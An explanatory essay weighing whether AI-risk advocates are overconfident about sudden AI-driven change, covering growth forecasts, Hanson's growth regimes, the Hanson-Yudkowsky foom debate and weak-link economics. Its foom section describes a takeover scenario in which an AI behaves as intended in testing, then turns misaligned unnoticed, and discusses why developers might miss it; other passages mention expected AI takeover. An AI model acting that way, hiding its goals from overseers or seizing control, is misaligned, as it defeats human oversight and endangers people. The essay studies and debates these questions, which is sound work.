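# Are AI-risk advocates overconfident about sudden change? The dispute over their method and over expert knowledge

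## The dispute over sudden change and whose knowledge counts

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, economists, forecasters and philosophers disagree about how suddenly advanced AI will change the world, and about whose knowledge helps to judge this. AI-risk advocates argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Many of them also hold the rapid-change view, that AI will soon improve itself, surpass humans and transform the world within years. They expect this change to be so sharp that much of our knowledge from economics, history and other fields will stop applying. Critics reply that established knowledge does not stop applying so easily, and that the advocates are more confident about such a sharp change than their evidence justifies.

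### Two forecasts for the next ten years

The disagreement shows up in forecasts of economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas judged growth above 10% a year in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" over the next 10 to 15 years. They offered 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, against roughly 2% now. At 4.7% a year, an economy would still double in fifteen years. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they doubt that it will quickly raise output, and they have bet money that US growth per head will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

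The advocates' best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. It predicted that superhuman AI would have an impact over the next decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". Others who expect rapid change have given figures for economic growth. Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which allows for growth of 30% a year or more. An economy growing at 30% a year would be nearly fourteen times as large after ten years, compared with about 1.6 times at 5%.

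The gap is typical of the two camps. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) discusses a set of such forecasts that the economist Tom Cunningham assembled. Economists almost uniformly expect AI's effect on growth to stay below 3% a year, while AI insiders expect far more, possibly as much as 30%.

AI-risk advocates usually accept the data behind economists' forecasts but object that the data come from a world without artificial general intelligence (AGI). Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025) that the textbook words "labor" and "capital" carry unspoken assumptions that AGI will break. By AGI he means chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do on their own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, conducting research and learning new skills.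 A firm could manufacture such a system like a machine, yet the system could do a person's work. On this view, the long record of machines replacing some tasks while workers moved on to others is a poor guide to AGI's effects, because AGI could do the other tasks too.

The post, titled *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* on the Alignment Forum, drew a long argument there. One commenter defended the economists, writing that they leave out AIs that start businesses or stage coups because they do not expect AIs to have such abilities, not because the concept of capital has misled them. If that is right, the dispute is more about what AI will be able to do than about economics. But another commenter, who identified as a professor of economics, sided with Byrnes and described colleagues who tacitly assume that AI will always be a tool that people use.

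Economists outside that forum also disagree. In July, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *We are driving in the fog* that hundreds of them admit they are "flying blind" on AI. The title comes from the economist Anton Korinek, who finds it extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next.

### The vocabulary of the argument

Both camps borrow terms from forecasting, such as "regime change", a shift after which earlier regularities, such as the rate of economic growth, no longer hold. A forecaster in 1750 who extended the slow growth of earlier centuries would have missed the industrial economy. Critics of the rapid-change view can accept that another such shift is possible. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is known for treating AI as a "normal technology", whose effects can be understood in much the same way as those of earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to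 work on?*, Narayanan (2026) holds that this framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity arrives, such as through self-improving AI. He adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Forecasters who take the outside view predict how a case will turn out from similar past cases. They might argue that AI will probably take decades to change how people live, because electricity and the internet did. Those who take the inside view use a causal model of the case itself, and might argue that each generation of AI should arrive sooner than the last because AI systems now write much of the code for their successors.

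The outside view requires a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares the new one. The choice of class can determine the forecast. One commenter in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* said that economists typically look back about a hundred years and see roughly constant growth, whereas growth over a longer period "really does look like an explosion". Both readings take the outside view and differ only in how much history they include.

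### Three claims, each with a direction and a speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams divides the rapid-change view, which he calls "the superintelligence perspective", into three claims. He says each combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. The first claim concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, so each advance helps produce the next.

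| Claim | Direction | Speed and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent recursive self-improvement | AI does more of the work of building better AI | AI does most of that work within a few years, and progress then accelerates dramatically |
| Imminent superintelligence | AI surpasses people at more cognitive tasks | AI soon far exceeds the most capable humans at virtually all of them |
| Imminent transformation | AI changes how people live and what they produce | A century of technological progress fits into a decade, or growth reaches rates without precedent |

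A person can accept every entry in the middle column and reject every entry on the right, and Williams roughly leans that way. Evidence for the direction of change is also weaker evidence for its speed. Williams cites the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. The trend leaves little doubt about where software work is going, but it does not by itself show how long the doubling will last, or how soon a hospital or a building firm will work differently.

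The claims also depend on one another. In the usual account, self-improvement produces superintelligence, which produces the transformation. An objection to self-improvement therefore weakens all three claims, while an objection about slow adoption weakens only the claim about transformation. Moll and Imas object mainly to that claim, since they expect capabilities to explode but still expect only single-digit growth.

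### The forecast of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published one of the most aggressive current versions of the rapid-change view. The group was responding to an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

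Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out from this that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then forecast two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher. At roughly this point a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. The forecasters all think this will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much.
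- AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Their probabilities that this arrives before 2028 run from 35% to 65%.

Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's fuller model gives a median of February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in haste and may have made modelling errors, but they think such errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

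Both milestones concern what AI can do. A system could be capable of automating all white-collar work before it has automated any of it, and the economists' forecast concerns the gap between that capability and actual automation.

The group's dates have moved considerably, both later and earlier. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. A month later, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. About three months after that, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

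The METR estimate then surprised even Kokotajlo, the group's boldest forecaster. Less than three months earlier, his version of the model had put the chance of so large an acceleration by November 2026 at under 4%.

Some advocates now expect events even sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz's survey of reactions also has a section on the many sceptics.

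### Rapid change and doom are separate predictions

Enormous economic growth would ordinarily make people wealthier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, and one of the company's researchers has advised people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. Predicting catastrophe requires a further premise, that people will fail to control the AI they build. Lifland and colleagues state this premise separately when they write that companies are "not on track" to align a superhuman AI researcher. Someone who thinks alignment is manageable can accept all of their dates and still expect a good outcome.

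Catastrophe is also conceivable without sudden change. A commenter in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* expects AIs to quickly account for most of what happens in the world, but doesn't specify how quickly and allows that the outcome may be a few years or even decades away. In this scenario, the change probably looks like prosperity to people, and essentially nobody opposes it. Humanity ends up as "a tiny little ignorable thing in the corner", possibly with no survivors, without any need for a takeover. Although the commenter expects these changes to be fast, they could also happen slowly.

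The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, also separates AI safety from AI doom. The distinction seems useful because experts can take AI risks seriously and still think people exaggerate them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough.

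### How much doom, and who is a "doomer"

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99%, according to Field, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts his at effectively zero.

Advocates' own estimates span much of that range. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are nearly certain, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows, though their claim is conditional on someone building it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gives a much lower estimate. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, also quoted there, gives "maybe 20%" within a single year, but for a broader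 event that covers death, enslavement and collateral damage such as major wars.

These numbers are not directly comparable, because Hubinger's covers ten years, Shlegeris's covers one, and the claim in the book's title has no date. Critics who treat them as one claim can end up rebutting the wrong one. An argument that nobody could be nearly certain of extinction counts against Yudkowsky and Soares but not against Hubinger. To answer him, a critic has to show that even one chance in ten is too high, or that nobody can responsibly put a number on such an event.

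"Doomer", a term used mostly by critics, blurs the same differences. *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns*, an attack on AI-safety legislation, accuses "AI Doomers" of possibly doing "irreparable damage to AI research". Field, who wants experts to take the risks more seriously, lists the term as name-calling, along with "accelerationist" for the other side. But some advocates happily apply it to themselves, including the economics professor who sided with Byrnes, a "self-proclaimed doomer".

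### The two charges and the basic reply

The parties agree on more than their name-calling suggests. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a set of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that opposing speakers rarely disagree about current facts. On existential risk, they disagree about forecasts and about what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree on the present state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Better facts about today's systems would not directly settle these questions, so much of the argument is now about who is entitled to make predictions, and how firmly.

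Critics accuse advocates of dismissing established fields. For example, one post claimed that an education in economics makes people "dumber" about AI. A commenter called the post "unnecessarily uncharitable" and added that economists' scepticism towards grandiose claims makes them more correct on average. Critics also accuse advocates of unearned confidence. The computer scientist Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, makes this charge most forcefully. His *The Doom Franchise* (2026) compares today's AI forecasters with the modellers who predicted ecological collapse in the 1970s, and says that computers give such prophecies an "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations".

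The advocates' basic reply is that economic regularities describe a world in which only humans could do certain things, so no one can use them to show that such a world will last. In the exchange under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a defender of the post objected to economists who treat the lack of precedent as proof that AGI is impossible, not to those who accept that AGI would have extreme consequences but doubt that it is coming. The defender also returned the charge of overreach, arguing that an economist who calls it obvious that AGI is far off has taken sides between two groups of AI experts on a technical question outside economics.

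## The argument from economic history against a sudden jump

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who spent nine years as a computer researcher. He answers the claim that economic regularities will not survive advanced AI by looking at the few occasions when growth changed pace, rather than extending today's growth rate. He expects the next change to resemble those earlier ones. He thinks another great speed-up is coming and that AI will probably cause it, but he disputes the idea of "foom", a very fast jump by one AI system or project to overwhelming capability.

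### Three growth regimes and a fourth

Hanson divides human history into eras of foraging, farming and industry, and argues that the world economy doubled at a fairly steady interval within each. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row extends the pattern.

| Regime | Doubling time | Speed-up over the regime before | Length of the switch |
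|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | a few millennia |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | a few centuries |
| Next, if the pattern holds | three weeks to three months | 60 to 250 times | under 15 years |

Dividing fifteen years by 250 gives a new doubling time of about three weeks, and dividing by 60 gives three months. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. At the 30% annual growth that Aschenbrenner allows for, it would take more than two and a half years to double.

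Each switch also took less time than the economy had needed to double under the old regime. One took a few millennia, after a regime in which doubling took 250,000 years, and the following one took a few centuries, after a regime in which it took 900 years. The next switch should therefore take less than 15 years. In a 2023 post, *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson estimated that it would take roughly a decade, after which the economy "may double every few months or faster". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply to the post, quotes this passage.

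His 2008 article gave a shorter doubling time, between a week and a month. Starting the division from six years instead of fifteen gives roughly that range. Six years is the doubling time in Hanson's preferred statistical model for industry once it has fully displaced the older economy. Hanson built that model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), using 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. It combines an old growth mode *x* with a new one *y* by the formula (*x*^a + *y*^a)^(1/a). When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. Larger values make the switch to the faster mode more abrupt, and smaller ones make it more gradual. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming.

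Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from the data up to 1900. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the shift to industry forty years too late. He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

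History alone does not show what would cause a fourth regime. Hanson suggests AI, because most other inventions affect too little of the economy. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up a small share of output in rich countries, whereas about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages. Machines that did most mental work only as well as people would therefore be enough to start a new regime. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson expected the first such machines to be "ems", computer copies of scanned human brains. He thus expects a bigger change than many AI-risk advocates do, but he disputes that it will start in one place, that it will be too fast for anyone to respond, and that it will probably be a disaster.

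### The 2008 debate

Hanson first argued this at length against Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson wrote that the two agreed on much, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and would bring almost unprecedented risk. By his account, they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

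Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool. It makes tools that improve its other tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build such a self-improving set of tools with computers. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

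Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the engineers' brains. Better tools helped the engineers, but their brains stayed the same, as human brains had throughout the history of science. He argued that an AI that could redesign itself would improve its own ability to make improvements. If it were too weak, it would make no progress, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Past some threshold of ability, each improvement would make the next one easier to find.

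Engelbart's failure is good evidence that better tools do not by themselves produce runaway improvement. But he never had a feedback loop that improved the researcher as well as the tools, so his case is poor evidence about what such a loop would do. Neither side could point to a past case that settled the matter.

By 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky had narrowed their dispute to who would benefit from an intelligence explosion. They debated whether the first movers would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He thought the result was probably not very informative, since contrarians usually win such debates.

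### Innovation in small pieces

Whether one project could race ahead depends partly on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large advances. Hanson set out his evidence in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

Hanson's most concrete measure is citations. Most papers receive few, and the handful cited most account for a relatively small fraction of the total. The pattern is the same in every field, including mathematics, where people like to think that a few elegant results matter most. Studies of innovation in general find many small advances and an occasional bigger one. Hanson also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which performance rose fairly smoothly and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Big ideas usually need many small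 ones before they work, which smooths progress further.

He expects intelligence to follow the same pattern. In industry, education and biology, most of the value comes from many specialised tools and relatively little from the most general ones, so he thinks a mind is also a large collection of tools that are not fully general. He suggested that people who expect one great discovery think of intelligence as something a brilliant mathematician has, and assume it rests on a few simple principles.

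Lumpiness greatly affects how much warning people get. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, it has a 1-in-200 chance of arriving next year, which Hanson admits is high enough to justify preparing now, whereas if it depends on many thousands of small advances, it might arrive 10% earlier or later than expected but has almost no chance of arriving next year.

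The evidence has limits. Citations measure what other scholars found useful to mention, and Hanson allowed that fields might differ in some more fundamental sense. His account of human origins also suggests that small changes can have large effects. He thinks people differ from chimpanzees mostly through modest improvements in watching, copying and making sounds, which together passed a threshold and allowed culture to accumulate. On this account, humans took over the planet without needing a change in the brain's basic design.

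A more serious problem is that lumpiness has little to do with speed. An idea that nobody else has would be a lump, and Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that one such idea will decide everything. But the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 does not depend on such an idea. In that forecast, automated researchers make the usual small advances much faster than people do. Citation counts cannot show that this is impossible. A better objection would be that some steps of research are hard to automate and slow down the rest, as in economists' weak-link models.

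### What foom would require

In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson listed the unusual things that would all have to happen in a foom scenario. As *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and summarises them, they are roughly these:

- One small venture finds a single extremely potent innovation, and stops others from using it while the venture grows from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world combined.
- Its system becomes far smarter in nearly all important areas, and also solves the coordination problems that come with its enormous size.
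- The system is a full agent with its own plans and goals, not merely a tool.
- Its behaviour matched its owners' goals in testing but becomes almost entirely misaligned after the explosion, and nobody notices or stops it in time.

Hanson argues that each item is unlikely given past experience and that the scenario needs all of them, though he does not call it impossible. But the items are not independent. A system that could coordinate a vast organisation would probably also be good at keeping secrets, so anyone who grants one item should consider some of the others more likely.

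*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers the list item by item. A superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch, so it would not need to worry about competitors. It would be far more capable than it needed to be to coordinate itself. And a system that was not already an agent would need only a small modification to become one. In the comments, Hanson objected that these answers assume the AI is already superintelligent. "You can't invoke its super intelligence to explain why its owners fail to notice," he wrote. The AI has to grow from ordinary to superintelligent while people are watching, without the help of powers it will only have later.

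This is Hanson's best point in the exchange, and a commenter responded with an explanation that does not rely on superintelligence. The commenter wrote that developers have no good measure of which capabilities are dangerous and no automatic cut-offs that would halt training if a model crossed some limit. Even if an alarm did sound, managers might find nothing obviously wrong and carry on, or staff might leave for a less cautious rival. This makes the early stages of the scenario much more plausible. It also shifts the dispute to how carefully companies test their systems, and economic history is little help in settling that.

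Hanson's confidence in testing depends on the transition taking a decade, which he thought would give developers "plenty of time" to notice problems. But in the 2008 debate he had written that the next transition "would take a few years at most". According to the IEEE Spectrum article, if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Developers could repair a software fault in five years, but it is not clear that they could learn to control a new kind of worker that runs most of the economy.

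Hanson is optimistic because he expects many competing AI ventures. He argues that people already keep large organisations mostly under control, although these are "super-intelligences" compared with any one person. Some AI ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but if each were only a small part of the world, "bio humans as a whole would do fine". Wages might fall too low to live on, but the owners of land and businesses would become so rich that a small share of their wealth could support everyone. In response to concerns about AIs with alien values, Hanson points out that every generation has had to watch the next one's values drift. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him comparing such concerns to worries about admitting too many immigrants or giving young people too much freedom to question tradition.

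*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* complains that all of this describes a world that has already avoided foom. If one system can outgrow all the others together, competition no longer restrains it. Hanson says there is no historical precedent for one tiny part of the world suddenly exterminating the rest. Yet in 2008 he noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth. He argued that information leaks between competitors far more easily now, which is why the pioneers of farming and industry dominated less completely. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes his reassurance depend on how well AI companies can keep their secrets.

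### Few transitions and poor data

The simplest objection to Hanson's forecast is that he has very little to extrapolate from, since his table contains only two switches. He sometimes adds the arrival of humans as a third, but his measure of growth before then is the size of animal brains, which he admits is not directly comparable with economic output.

Hanson's own results show that so few past transitions only loosely constrain predictions about the next one. The two models in his 1998 paper fit the record almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but his preferred model suggests a new doubling time of about one to two weeks, while the other allows anything from 18 days to four years. The suggested dates for the transition range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and on which earlier regime the industrial one is assumed to resemble.

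The numbers are also doubtful. Hanson's data include only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an informal study of premodern growth, found most of the available figures extremely unreliable. One influential set of estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

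This objection defeats any precise forecast. On such evidence, a transition of either two years or thirty would be no great surprise. Hanson did call his preferred model's new doubling time "a remarkably precise estimate", but when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. Hanson can also turn the objection against advocates who cite humanity's long-run acceleration as a reason to expect another explosion, since they rely on much the same data.

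### The bomb analogy

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a different objection, that a break with past trends is no evidence about whether a mechanism works. If we wanted to know whether a 100-megaton nuclear bomb accidentally dropped on New York would cause human extinction, we would calculate the energy released and its effects. It would be odd to argue that extinction is unlikely because earlier economic transitions took centuries, whereas a nuclear explosion takes minutes.

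The essay adds that people know not to use the economic trend here only because they have already thought about the physics. If the physics had predicted a slow economic disruption, they might have used the trend. The choice of method would then depend on the causal analysis the method was supposed to replace.

The bomb analogy shows that no growth record can rule out a mechanism we understand. But we understand bombs because people have built and exploded them. Nobody has seen an AI foom, and Hanson doubts the mechanism that would produce one. In the comments he wrote that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating rates and appealed only to uncertainty. The critic replied that possible AI designs include simple ones that could plan their way to almost any goal, so the path to the first of them need not be long. That may be right, but it shows only that a fast path could exist,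 not how likely one is.

So the analogy shows that Hanson's trend cannot rule out a sudden jump, though it remains a starting estimate. How far to move from that estimate depends on how well the causal story has been tested, and in that respect the story about self-improvement is much closer to Engelbart's plan than to a bomb.

### Which trend to extend

People who agree to follow the historical record can still disagree about what it shows. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each successive doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. That looks more like one long acceleration than a series of separate regimes, at least until the 1970s, after which doublings took 20 years or more.

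A detailed comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that growth accelerated continuously. It says that three separate exponentials need more parameters than a single accelerating curve and fit the data since 1500 very poorly. The study itself leaned toward a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution, which it found at least as consistent with the evidence. Hanson had also tried an accelerating curve, but it fitted much worse than his own models, with an average error of 10%, and implied infinite output in 2004.

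Extending the past half-century of economic growth gives a forecast of a few per cent a year, while extending Hanson's regimes gives a jump to an economy that doubles in weeks or months. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says it is unclear whether to rely on the very long acceleration or the recent stagnation. Hanson also compares current worry about AI to earlier bursts of worry about automation, which he says have come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s and have always been wrong. His critic regards those cases as irrelevant because none of the earlier machines came near human-level intelligence.

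In a post in his collection with Hanson, Yudkowsky recommends the outside view for problems that resemble many earlier ones and that people are habitually too optimistic about. When the underlying causes change, he would reason from those causes instead, but only to loose conclusions such as "things should speed up here". His example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, so if minds running a million times faster replaced them, he would expect faster progress regardless of the earlier trend.

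The rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much faster, so it is compatible with Hanson's decade as well as with a takeover in a week. Hanson answered that economists' concepts of growth had an advantage over Yudkowsky's because thousands of researchers had tested them on many different systems over decades. That gives him a better basis for a starting estimate, but it doesn't show that the concepts will still work when the researchers are machines. In 2019 he conceded the general principle: "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant."

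### "At least a century"

Hanson's own forecasts show how much the choice of trend matters. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he wrote that the economy might enter a faster regime within about 50 years. In the 2019 interview, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had not abandoned his theory of growth, but he based the later estimate instead on the progress that experienced AI researchers reported in their own specialities. He trusted these reports more than the researchers' forecasts for AI as a whole, which tended to be around 40 or 50 years, because he thought people neglect the messy obstacles when they consider a distant goal in the abstract.

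Hanson also thought the current boom looked like earlier ones. In a later podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said the boom was nearer its end, or at least past its peak. He gave very fast AI progress a probability of more than one in a thousand, but was not sure how much more.

The boom did not end, and progress on long software tasks sped up from 2024. Even Moll and Imas accept that capabilities are exploding. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by around 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%, and that Anthropic's then tripled in one quarter of 2026. Most of the forecast century is still to come, but its assumption that AI would keep advancing at its earlier pace has already failed. Hanson's preferred sign of real change, the automation of most jobs, has not appeared,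 and rich economies still grow at about 2% a year.

Hanson's theory of growth has fared better than his timeline. He suggested in his 1998 paper that a new regime would first appear as a small sector growing at roughly the new pace, long before it affected the economy as a whole. Revenue that triples in a quarter doubles about every two months, within the range of three weeks to three months that Hanson's figures imply for the next regime. But one company's best quarter is weak evidence, and Hanson warned in the same paper that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them.

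## The argument from growth economics and slow adoption

Hanson's regimes describe how growth changed pace in the past, but they do not show how much output a given advance in AI would add, which is the question most growth economists who study AI start from. These economists generally accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but they think AI-risk advocates leave out the rest of the economy, including the tasks that machines cannot yet do and the organisations that have to change before they can use the machines they have.

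### How far apart the forecasts are

Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compared 14 forecasts, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI would add to economic growth. Twelve put the figure below three percentage points a year. The lowest, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, was 0.07 points, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast 1.5. The remaining two forecasts were far higher. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh estimated growth of about 18% a year if AI automates all work within 20 years, and the GATE model, from the research group Epoch AI, projected 30% a year by 2035.

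Korinek also co-wrote one of the twelve lower forecasts, which added 2.8 points. It assumed that AI would make office workers about 30% more productive and speed up innovation somewhat, while his 18% forecast assumed machines that can do everything. His forecasts therefore fall on both sides of the gap because they make different assumptions about the technology. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years, partly because the model might be wrong.

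Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complained that most academic forecasts assume AI will not improve. If so, they are poor evidence against people who expect it to improve a lot. But the 30% forecasts are not typical of the AI industry. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median forecast was 2.5% annual growth in every group surveyed, including employees of AI companies. The survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run, covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and about 400 members of the public.

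### Acemoglu's arithmetic

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, the best-known low one, is that AI will raise US productivity by a total of about 0.7% over ten years. As Cunningham sets out, Acemoglu took 20% of US work tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs on those tasks would fall by 27%, and since labour is only part of what a task costs, their total cost would fall by about 15%. Multiplying 15% by 4.6% gives the 0.7% gain.

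Acemoglu then lowered his estimate to 0.53%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. Such tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives diagnosing a cough and hiring the right candidate as examples of harder tasks, where success depends on context and may not show for a long time.

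The inputs reflect evidence from one point in time. The 23%, for example, comes from a study of computer vision. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Yet the formula gives modest answers even for much better AI. If 60% of tasks were exposed and firms could profitably automate 70% of those, the gain at Acemoglu's savings rate would still be only about 6.5% over ten years. For explosive growth, AI would have to do the work for far less than it costs today or produce new ideas that raise productivity elsewhere, and the calculation includes neither.

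### Why infinite output of some things is not enough

Many economists expect moderate growth even if AI does some work at almost no cost, because tasks that are hard to speed up, called weak links, limit the output of the whole process. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) traces this idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

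Suppose an economy needs two equally important kinds of task, and call the amounts of them *x* and *y*. How much a shortage of one hurts depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind makes up for less of the other. At an elasticity of one half, output is

1 / (0.5/*x* + 0.5/*y*).

If *x* and *y* are both 1, output is 1. If AI then increases *x* without limit while *y* stays at 1, the term 0.5/*x* approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. The economy becomes only twice as rich, even with unlimited amounts of half the things it needs. If AI takes over 90% of tasks, the remaining term is 0.1 and output rises tenfold. At 99% it rises a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

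The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general rule. If the automated tasks make up a share *s* of the economy and the elasticity is *σ*, unlimited output of those tasks multiplies total output by (1/(1−*s*)) raised to the power *σ*/(1−*σ*). The result is very sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Gain from automating 50% | Gain from automating 90% |
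|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 1,000 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 or more, no task is essential, and unlimited output of any one task makes total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, at which the remaining tasks limit total output. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country less than 1% richer. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would make it a little under 20% richer.

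These calculations hold the rest of the economy fixed. But if AI did all the office work, the office workers could do other jobs. In the two-task example, moving everyone to *y* would double it and raise output to 4 instead of 2. In the 90% case, output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold if people did their new jobs as well as the workers already in them. Retraining clerks as electricians takes years, so the lower figures are a better guide to a sudden change than to a gradual one.

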